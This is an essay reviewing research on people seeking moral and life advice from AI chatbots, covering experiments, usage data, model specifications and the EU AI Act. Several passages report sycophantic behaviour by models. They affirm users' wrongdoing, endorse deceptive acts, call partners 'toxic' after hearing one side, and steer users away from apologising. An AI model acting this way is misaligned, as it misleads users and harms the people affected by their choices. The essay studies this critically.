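The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice on 50 dilemmas with advice from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but saw no significant difference in nuance. In the team's other study, participants also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to ordinary people's, though the differences were small.

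The 900 raters were judging advice to somebody else. Nobody acted on it or found out how things went for the people who had written to the column. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised another objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. Someone who reads quickly may dislike an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time, and Marcus sees no reason to trust the average of many casual judgements over Appiah's. Marcus is right that these ratings can't establish who gave the better advice, but they do show that readers found nothing obviously missing from advice by something that has never loved or lost anyone.

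Scientific American reports that another comparison with Appiah, by a team at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, found "no significant difference" between the perceived value of his advice and that of GPT-4, an older model. The judges included ethics experts and students as well as 100 people recruited online, so Marcus's complaint about casual readers applies less. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot at the same university that used 20 of Appiah's columns. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example so that raters wouldn't just be choosing between two writing styles.

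In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without being told which ones GPT-4 had written. They rated GPT-4's more highly, but the human evaluations came from university undergraduates, and the raters saw only ten pairs of answers. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to GPT-4's writing style. If that is right, the ratings are weak evidence about its moral judgement, and people seeking advice may be just as easily impressed by good prose.

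### Guessing who wrote it

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether people could tell its written answers from a person's. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) applied this idea to moral judgement. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said how far they agreed with it. An earlier version, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), used 60 scenarios and models from the GPT-3.5 family, which are several generations old.

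People guessed whether a person or a machine had written a justification more accurately than chance, but were right less than 75% of the time. They didn't prefer the human justifications overall, and in especially difficult moral scenarios they preferred the machine's. However, they were less likely to agree with a justification they believed a machine had written, even if a person had written it.

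Garcia and colleagues found that participants tended to disagree with justifications that weighed benefits against drawbacks, possibly because they expected AI to reason that way. People may mark advice down once they think it comes from a machine, but they may also dislike a justification first and then guess that a machine wrote it. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations because participants formed their own beliefs about the author. To separate them, researchers have to assign the author's name themselves.

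### The same words with a different author

Suppose the daughter receives the message "That sounds exhausting, and I'm so sorry you're facing it alone" and values it less after learning that a machine wrote it. The words haven't changed, so they can't be the reason.

Rubin and colleagues (2025) report nine studies with 6,282 people in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Participants received supportive replies written by a language model, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written the replies. Participants who believed this found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and was smaller for those that only showed understanding.

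That pattern is the best experimental evidence here that people value an adviser's capacity to feel. People who merely distrusted machines should have marked down every kind of reply. Still, the label "human" also suggests that someone gave up time to write, could have chosen not to, and would remember the conversation. The daughter could value her aunt's message for any of these reasons. The experiment also measures how people receive comfort, but she may not need an adviser who shares her feelings to tell her whether the home is safe at night.

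*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people compared AI and human replies to accounts of personal experiences. The human replies included some from trained crisis responders. Participants preferred the AI replies and rated them as more compassionate, even when they knew which replies came from AI.

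But these participants were reading replies to other people, so they could admire the writing without wanting the writer's company. They also compared different texts, whereas Rubin and colleagues kept the text the same. A machine may write a more attentive message than a crisis responder with a queue of callers, and the same message may still mean more if the reader believes a person wrote it.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people rated a machine's empathy above a human's but chose to receive the human's. A company that wanted high ratings might therefore let a machine write its messages, and might get even higher ratings by hiding that it did. Hiding it would exploit people's preference for human empathy by passing off the machine's messages as a person's.

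### Following a recommendation without its reasons

People who prefer human advisers may still accept advice from machines. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas to test whether and why people change their moral judgements after advice. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

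In the first of three studies, 189 people in Britain read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. Some read advice to do the generous thing, and others to look after themselves. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy." Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

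Participants who read the selfish advice answered roughly 13 to 15 points more selfishly than those who read the generous advice. Whether the advice was attributed to the philosopher or to ChatGPT made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. On average, they rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and the generous advice at 79.

The first study couldn't show which kind of advice had moved people, because nobody answered before reading it. The second study fixed this by having its 490 participants judge a dilemma first. They then tried out an assistant called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Everyone then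 returned to the first dilemma and saw normal advice under AdviceAI's name.

By the paper's estimates, selfish advice moved participants about 17.6 points towards the selfish option, whether AdviceAI's earlier advice had been useful or absurd. Generous advice had a smaller effect. Participants noticed the difference in quality, since they rated the useful version far higher, but it didn't affect how much they followed the advice. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes users will learn from an assistant's track record, as the daughter might from her aunt's.

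People who ignore the adviser's record may be judging the argument instead, which would be reasonable. To test this, Landes and colleagues gave 663 new participants only selfish recommendations, from an assistant that had been useful so far. One group got ordinary reasons, such as the value of an extra $100. Another got no reasons, only the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The last group got the absurd reasons that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the sale.

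The study detected no difference in effect between advice with ordinary reasons and advice with none. Across those two groups, the average answer moved 8.4 points towards the selfish option, though it stayed on the generous side of the scale. The absurd reasons moved answers about seven points the other way. The researchers hadn't predicted this reversal, so it needs to be replicated. They conclude that participants defer to a recommendation unless something in it looks obviously wrong.

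Their explanation fits the earlier finding that ChatGPT's advice swayed people with or without a justification, but some participants may have supplied the missing reason themselves. The bare recommendation still reminded them that the laptop would fetch $100 more online, and few people need to be told why that favours selling it. The study could also have missed a small benefit from good reasons. A better test would use a consideration that people tend to overlook, such as the possibility that the father wanted a promise because he feared being abandoned, and compare advice that mentions it with advice that doesn't.

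If people do defer to bare recommendations, it matters whether the model gives the same one each time. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o the same question 1,000 times about the trolley problem, where someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. GPT-4o said yes in 41.5% of its answers and no in 30.7%, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. At those rates, two people who asked separately would have had about a one in four chance of getting opposite answers.

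A newer model in the study, o1-mini, answered yes to pulling the lever 99.2% of the time, so newer models can be more consistent on this kind of question. But when the researchers asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, 40.1% of o1-mini's answers were yes and 19.4% were no, while GPT-4o never answered yes. OpenAI has since replaced both models. The daughter, or anyone else worried about their successors, could spend ten minutes asking the same question in several fresh conversations.

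### Twenty minutes with a chatbot

Moving a slider about an imaginary laptop is very different from acting on advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the first version of a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem with health, work or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether people had followed the chatbot's advice and how they were doing.

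The researchers released a larger version in August 2026 that added two models. Yamashita (2026), on the Japanese news site ITmedia, and the Japanese website Studio Pahoo (2026) report the main results.

| | First version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed advice on a personal problem | 75.6% | 74.6% to 79.3%, depending on the group |
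| Followed advice in a chat about hobbies | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Lasting gain in well-being over the hobby chat | None found | None found |
| People who would have seen a potentially harmful reply without a filter | 22 | 73 |

The high rates of following should be treated with caution, because people reported their own behaviour and may have wanted to please the researchers. Comparison with the hobby group helps. More than half of that group also said they had followed advice, since chatbots give it even in conversations about gardening. The gap between the groups was about 16 percentage points in the first version and 19 to 24 in the second. The trial also does not show how many people would have acted anyway. Someone with a sore back who tells a chatbot that he ought to walk more may already have decided to do it.

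People also followed advice on serious matters. According to Studio Pahoo, an average of 64% did so when the problem was very severe, and more than 65% when the advice had high or very high stakes. "Stakes" means how much the advised action would change the user's life, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. In the first version, Luettgau and colleagues concluded that people don't adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences. People with a serious problem also have better reasons to act on sensible advice, which makes this less worrying than it would otherwise be. It would be more alarming if they had followed bad advice as readily as good, but the trial couldn't test this because the researchers filtered out replies that looked harmful.

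Luettgau and colleagues also gave some chatbots information from questionnaires about the user. In the first version, this raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were also more likely to act on advice they had found surprising, though the researchers didn't control how surprising it was. This might be a good sign, since an adviser who only repeats what someone already thinks adds little.

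### What counts as doing good

The trial's results on well-being were less impressive. According to Studio Pahoo, people felt better immediately after discussing either a problem or a hobby, but those who discussed a problem gained less. Within three weeks, both groups had returned to where they started. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Acting on advice may be good for people, or those with the energy to act may already have been starting to feel better.

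So a single conversation seems to have changed what people did without making them measurably happier. The advice may still have been useful, because the control group also spent 20 minutes with an attentive chatbot, and the trial had no group that talked to a friend, a therapist or no one at all. One conversation is also a small dose. Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) describes a trial in which 486 American students either got a purpose-built well-being app for six weeks or joined a waiting list, and those with the app reported benefits. However, it is easier to show a benefit over a waiting list than over a chat about hobbies, because people who get nothing may be disappointed, and people who get an app may expect it to help.

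Well-being is also a narrow test of life advice. If the daughter moves her father, she may be sadder three weeks later because she misses him at breakfast, even if she decided well. Good moral advice often makes people feel worse for a time, for example by persuading them to apologise. The trial measured how the person asking for advice felt, but her father has at least as much at stake in the daughter's decision as she does.

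Researchers can measure the quality of a decision more directly when they know what a good one looks like. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gave 3,793 British and American adults scenarios designed to trigger well-known errors. One was the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue something because of what they have already put into it. The daughter might commit it if she kept her father at home only because she had already given up two days' pay a week to do so.

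Some participants got no AI advice, some could click to see it, some saw it automatically, and others saw advice that encouraged them to reflect on their decision. AI advice could reduce the errors, but how well it worked depended on the error and on how the researchers presented it. This is encouraging for the prudential part of life advice, but it is weaker evidence about the promise, because nobody has an agreed list of errors for that.

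People can also talk with a capable model without getting or using a good answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios, deciding what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now superseded, and others used whatever source they liked. The models identified the conditions well when researchers gave them a whole scenario, but participants struggled to get the same benefit from them. Some participants left out important details, the models misread some questions, and people didn't always take up a correct suggestion.

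The daughter could miss out on a good answer in the same way if she forgot to mention the slippers. An old friend who already knows about them has an advantage that doesn't depend on suffering or remorse.

### Advisers that take the user's side

The clearest evidence of harm concerns sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did.

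The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, describes the tests in more detail. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had ruled against the writer. On average, 51% of the models' answers were that the writer wasn't at fault, so the share of presumed mistakes left uncorrected was not far from the invented adviser B's 60%. Given thousands of statements about harmful acts, including deception, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

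The forum's votes on who behaved badly are a useful check on models that rarely produce a verdict against the user. The community could be mistaken, because its members read only one side of each dispute and may enjoy condemning strangers, but the models were given the same one-sided accounts.

The models often phrased their flattery as analysis. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* quotes a reply to someone who had pretended to be unemployed for two years to deceive a girlfriend. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The Decoder describes another case, in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up, while the most popular human answer explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

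Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 people read about an imaginary quarrel. In another, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or less so. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to the other model, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imaginary quarrel, at about two points and one and a half points. A further experiment brought the total number of participants in the published paper to 2,405.

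These are statements of intention, and nobody checked who apologised. Since both groups talked to a chatbot, some of the gap may have come from the less sycophantic model making people more willing to apologise. Either way, people's views of similar quarrels differed depending on which model they talked to. The sycophantic model's replies also mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to take that person's point of view into account. The Solomon experiments suggested that people reason better about a quarrel when they step back from it, and a sycophantic adviser seems to keep them focused on their own side.

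Participants still rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. According to Stanford University, they also judged both models equally objective, so they apparently didn't notice the bias. A company that trained its assistant on users' ratings could therefore make the advice worse while the ratings improved.

If the daughter told such an assistant that her brother never helps, it might agree that he is selfish, and she might not ring him, even though he could have taken two evenings a week. She would be pleased with the conversation, but her father and her brother, who never had a chance to reply, would be worse off.

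It is less clear whether flattery also makes people act on advice. In the first version of their AI Security Institute paper, Luettgau and colleagues found no link between a model's overall sycophancy and how often people followed its advice. In an unplanned analysis of separate kinds of sycophancy, they found that more flattery was associated with people following advice more often. However, people who seek compliments may differ from other users in many ways.

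### Newer models and repeated use

According to Stanford University, the researchers found ways to reduce sycophancy in language models, and even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. Because sycophancy can change, the 2025 figures for the 11 models can't show how often a current model flatters people.

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 with two popular human replies to each of 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Raters who gave advice in their work, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, judged the replies without knowing who had written them. They ranked both models above the most popular human reply. The gap widened when the raters considered long-term benefit, but they were only predicting that benefit, and nobody followed up with the people who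 had asked for advice. Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data.

GPT-5 was the more advanced model, and the raters found it slightly less sycophantic, but they preferred GPT-4o on everything else. Many users had also asked OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back after GPT-5 came out. The raters also judged GPT-4o's advice more likely to work, so their preference doesn't prove that they wanted flattery. It does show that people can prefer the more sycophantic of two models, which gives a company a reason to hesitate before making its models less sycophantic. OpenAI has since superseded both models.

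Most of these experiments lasted one session, but people may consult the same assistant for years. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some talked to a model with no information about them, some to one given summaries of their earlier conversations, and others to one given a profile from a questionnaire.

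How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mostly because of repeated use and less because of the information it had about them. Seeking advice from AI could also affect how willing people said they were to seek it from other people. In a pilot, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional than necessary, so they changed its instructions to prevent this. They also discuss research by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice affected how satisfied people were with their social lives.

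If that effect persists over months, an assistant could do harm without giving a bad answer. The daughter might find her aunt slow and argumentative by comparison and stop ringing her, and then have nobody to sit with her father while she slept.

AI can also help the aunt advise the daughter. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues had a language model find gaps in human replies and revise them lightly. Raters ranked these revised human replies best overall, while revised GPT-4o replies did best on expected long-term benefit. If the aunt wrote three rambling pages about nursing her own mother, an assistant could organize them and suggest that she mention what a night carer costs. As long as it invented nothing and she checked the result, the daughter would get a clearer letter that still drew on the aunt's own experience.

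## What records of use and surveys show

In most of these experiments, researchers asked people to talk to a chatbot. Records of ordinary use show how often people seek life advice on their own. On 29 November 2026, *The New York Times* reported on an internal OpenAI document that an employee had given the paper. According to Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026), about 15% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, and nearly half of these concerned relationships or other interpersonal problems. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) repeats both figures from the same document. OpenAI hasn't published the document, so outsiders can't check how the company defined life advice.

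On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 15% would be 15 million. The *Times* reporter, Kashmir Hill, described some of the people who have such conversations. A hedge-fund worker in his late twenties asks ChatGPT and Claude to interpret messages from his dates, and gives Claude transcripts of the dates. A couple in their forties use ChatGPT as a mediator when an argument gets heated, because it slows the conversation down.

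Anthropic reported a lower figure for its own assistant in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Its researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The largest topics were health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%).

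By these figures, about 7% of ChatGPT conversations but only 0.7% of Claude conversations are requests for relationship advice. The companies probably defined their categories differently, and "interpersonal problems" is broader than "relationships". Their users also differ, since about 40% of Claude conversations in an earlier sample involved software development.

Neither figure measures how much of the advice is moral. Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and ethics was a separate topic. The daughter's conversation would probably go under health or relationships, so her promise would not be counted under ethics.

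OpenAI's published research is less helpful on this point. Its *How people are using ChatGPT* (September 2025) reports that most conversations focus on everyday tasks. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports newer OpenAI data in which "practical advice" was the largest category, at 28.1% of requests. But that category might include questions such as how to unblock a sink, so it is not a reliable measure of life advice.

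### Asking for a verdict

A count of topics doesn't distinguish a daughter who asks the assistant what to look for in a care home from one who asks it to choose the home. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that difference in *LLMs as Oracles*. They define "oracle" use as treating a language model as an authority on a subjective personal question. The table applies their scheme to questions the daughter might ask.

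| What she wants | Using the model as an oracle | Using it to help her think |
|---|---|---|
| To understand someone | Interpreter: "Why did Dad make me promise?" | Contextualizer: "What might he have been afraid of?" |
| A judgement | Evaluator: "Am I wrong to break my promise?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see a promise like this?" |
| A decision | Decision-maker: "Should I take the room?" | Strategist: "What are my options for the next fortnight?" |
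| Words to send | Ghost-writer: "Write to my brother and tell him." | Editor: "Make this letter to my brother kinder." |

The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each prompt to one of the eight roles or to none. Its labels matched those of each of two human annotators a little over 70% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance.

They first applied the scheme to about 68,000 prompts from two public collections. About 60,000 came from WildChat, a collection of prompts people sent to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. The other 8,526 came from ThoughtTrace, and 1,058 people wrote them in 2026. Most prompts fitted none of the roles. Among those that did, people treated the model as an oracle in over 90% of questions about understanding people or judging conduct, but in fewer than half of those about choosing what to do.

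The 90% is less alarming than it sounds because "Am I being unreasonable?" is how people normally talk, and someone who asks a friend this may be hoping the friend will disagree. Hardly anyone asks a friend for a list of perspectives. We can tell from the wording what people requested, but not whether they believed the answer.

In WildChat, the overall share of oracle prompts didn't change significantly over the fourteen months. Among personal questions, requests to interpret or judge a situation became more common, while requests for a range of options became less common. In ThoughtTrace, men and people aged 34 or under used the model as an oracle more than women and older people did.

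A longer record comes from 52 Americans who donated their chat histories, with 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The odds that a given person's personal question would be an oracle prompt rose by about 40% a year. At that rate, someone who asked half their personal questions that way would ask about 58% that way a year later. Oracle prompts didn't grow significantly as a share of all messages, partly because the donors asked the model to write things for them less often. But the donors also sent about twice as many messages each year, so the number of oracle prompts more than doubled.

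This is decent evidence that these 52 people changed their habits, because Cheng and colleagues compared each person with themselves. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because the researchers recruited only people who already used ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters, and most of those who qualified didn't finish the study. The models also changed over those years, and newer ones may be better at answering such questions.

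### Seeing one's own record

Before the donors saw any results, they ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. As a group, they ranked asking for different perspectives on a judgement second, when it was second from last, and asking for decisions third, when it was first. Some may have interpreted the descriptions differently from how the labelling model applied them, but nearly all later accepted the analysis as accurate.

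Two-thirds expressed surprise. One person asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Another said they doubted themselves a lot and worried about saying or doing the wrong thing. A third person said they asked for decisions when stressed, and went back to working things out for themselves once life returned to normal.

Nineteen said they intended to use AI less as an oracle. This may overstate their unhappiness, because the report described the two kinds of use as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of the first. When asked separately how much they used AI, 25 said the amount was about right and 23 said it was more than they wanted. Only six leaned towards an assistant that told them what to do, while 22 leaned towards one that helped them reach their own conclusions and 24 wanted an equal balance of the two.

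### Handing over judgement

Someone can ask for a verdict and then ignore it. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for more serious cases. These were conversations that might distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements, or take over decisions and actions that ought to express their own values.

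An automatic filter removed conversations of little relevance, such as technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, "none" meant that the assistant helped users clarify their own values. "Moderate" meant that users regularly asked it to judge, for example, whether they were good people. "Severe" meant that they systematically left moral judgements to it, for example by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance.

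According to Anthropic's summary, severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle contained a moderate or severe case of some kind.

The severe rates are less precise than they look. The researchers checked Claude's ratings against human ones and found that over 95% were within one level, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Moderate cases of handing over value judgements occurred in about 1 in 210 conversations. If Claude mistakenly rated one moderate case as severe for every ten it rated moderate, those errors could account for the whole severe rate.

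The summaries of what happened are more informative. In some conversations about romantic relationships, users repeatedly asked whether they were wrong or whether their partner was manipulating them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, after hearing only one side. Other users sent relatives or former partners messages that Claude had written, and then regretted it. Some said, "It wasn't me." These users had mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts, and they rarely objected to them. They resemble Howell's Gary, who looks up every moral question in an app, though his app, unlike Claude, is always right.

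These ratings measure the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. In 0.018% of conversations, they found signs that users had acted against their own values. They found no demonstrable cases of users adopting value judgements that weren't their own. But they could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation, and people who have absorbed an assistant's values are unlikely to complain about it.

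### Why people ask a machine

In Wits University's *Advisor, confidant and friend (without benefits)* (2026), the psychologist Sumaya Laher attributes people's connection with chatbots to easy access, low cost and anonymity. She says anonymity matters most where people fear stigma, and that people expect a chatbot to be more objective than a friend. This is her opinion, not a survey result. Conversations with Claude offer some support, since Anthropic found users saying they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

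Several of these attractions depend on the assistant's lack of involvement. The daughter may not want to tell her brother that she shouts at their father, because he might bring it up in every later argument, or tell her aunt, because her aunt would worry. She won't have to face an assistant at family gatherings. If she tells only the assistant about the shouting, it can advise her on the problem she actually has, while her aunt, who has suffered and grieved, is advising her on a milder one.

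Her secret is safe from her brother, but the company may still use it. Michele van Eck, a law professor at Wits, warns that what people tell chatbots can be linked to the rest of their digital footprint and used for targeted marketing.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people ask more of a machine than of a person. They had 520 Americans discuss a decision they were unsure about with a language model labelled either as an AI or as another participant. People treated the model as an oracle in 20.0% of their messages when it was labelled as an AI and in 11.1% when it was labelled as a person. Part of the gap may come from how the models behaved while posing as people. The supposed person was also a stranger, and people might ask a trusted friend for a verdict more readily.

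Among those who talked to the "AI", people who had described AI in warmer terms were more likely to ask it for a verdict, so indifference can't be the only attraction. Some users seem to want a friendly adviser who has no place in their lives.

Jake Clay, a content creator in New York, told the Associated Press (2026) that he gets fewer texts from friends who want help interpreting a message from someone they like, because they now ask chatbots. He appreciated getting fewer requests but also found it sad. This is one man's experience. Only 22% of the people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned having sought support elsewhere, though the rest may have done so without mentioning it.

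### The company's interest in being asked again

The maker of the daughter's assistant gains if she keeps using it. Steven James, a computer scientist at Wits, thinks this directly affects the advice. He says a user who keeps talking shows that they like what the chatbot is doing, which reinforces the behaviour.

Users who rated their conversations with Claude gave approving ratings more often than usual when the conversation had moderate or severe potential for harm. Approval fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on Claude's values or scripts against their own, but it stayed high when they had acted on false beliefs. A company that collects ratings during a chat will therefore often get them before the user has any reason for regret.

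Training can build the same preference into an assistant. Companies often train assistants with a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Who's in Charge?* found that even such a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar conflict when they retrained four small models to leave more of the thinking to users. The new answers scored lower on an automatic measure of quality. In a test with 198 people, those asked which answer they preferred chose the new one 46% of the time. Those asked which would help them develop their own interpretation chose it 53% of the time, which is not statistically different from an even split. So people prefer verdicts only slightly, and a company could weaken that preference by asking a different question.

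People seem to ask a chatbot for verdicts slightly more often when it takes sides, whether it flatters or contradicts them. Cheng and colleagues also analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that contradicted them or one that did neither. Oracle prompts made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the one that did neither.

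None of this shows that a company has knowingly made its advice worse to keep people talking, and some of the evidence suggests otherwise. According to Faisal, OpenAI's staff warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice could inflame emotions, start analysing before it had enough context, and give definite answers to questions like "Will he love me again?" Anthropic published its assistant's failings and says it trained later models to flatter less. Stronger evidence of a corrupting interest would be an internal record of managers choosing higher usage over better advice, or a comparison of two models that differed only in whether users' ratings had influenced their training.

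### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose the daughter's conversation ends with "Perfect, thank you, I'll ring them tomorrow." A grader could tell from the transcript that she had asked for a decision and that the assistant had given one, but not whether she rang, whether her father settled, or whether the home was as good as she had said. The grader also couldn't tell whether she had thought about the promise for ten days before asking or had asked as soon as the question occurred to her.

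Automatic graders can detect some faults in how advice is given, such as sycophancy, which Anthropic found in 9% of conversations seeking guidance and 25% of those about relationships. These rates don't show whether the advice was right, since an adviser can bluntly disagree with someone and be wrong, or agree because the person is right. Anthropic also acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. Mediocre advice may have helped someone who had nobody else to ask, but it was a loss for anyone who would otherwise have gone to a patient aunt.

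Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance. To find out whether the daughter got good advice, interviewers would also have to talk to her father and brother, who appear in the transcript only as she described them.

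## How an assistant should describe its own standing

A reader can tell from the transcript alone whether the assistant claimed to have a mother, but not whether the daughter got good advice. The assistant's maker can also largely decide in advance how it describes itself. Companies and legislators have written rules about this, mostly to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. The daughter already knows she is talking to one, but she may not know how much that matters for her question.

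### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from its assistant. Under its rule on identity, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude must never deceive people into thinking they are talking to a person, and must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another character. Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid white lies and false impressions created with technically true statements. So Claude shouldn't comfort the daughter by saying or hinting that it has been through the same thing.

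Anthropic is less definite about whether Claude has feelings. According to Fortune (2026), the company acknowledges that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status" and wants neither to overstate nor to dismiss that possibility.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An August revision had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

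The new Spec also has a passage, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), about someone who might regret sending an angry email, or realise that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". The model may raise such points and help the person reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This would limit an adviser like Gogoshin's Hal, which can predict most of Adam's choices. An assistant could warn the daughter that she may regret breaking her promise, but it couldn't turn down the room for her just because it expected her to keep the promise.

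OpenAI has changed its approach to claims about experience at least once. In a forum comment on an earlier revision, Diacoumis welcomed a change from having the model deny consciousness outright to having it express uncertainty. In The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, OpenAI's Joanne Jang explains that when ChatGPT answers small talk with "I'm fine", it is following a conversational convention, not expressing a feeling. The company also deliberately gives ChatGPT no fictional backstory.

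These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons at once, so they teach a model little about hard cases. The daughter's case is hard because the values conflict. Caring for her might seem to mean sparing her a doubt that honesty would raise.

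Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to an experienced senior professional whom people trust to use judgement. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* argues that describing a model in such human terms carries risks for its users. The comparison is a reasonable way to explain why Anthropic prefers judgement to rigid rules. But if the assistant sounds like a seasoned social worker, the daughter may assume that it has helped many families through this and learned how things turned out.

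### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. It has been in force since 2 August 2026. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

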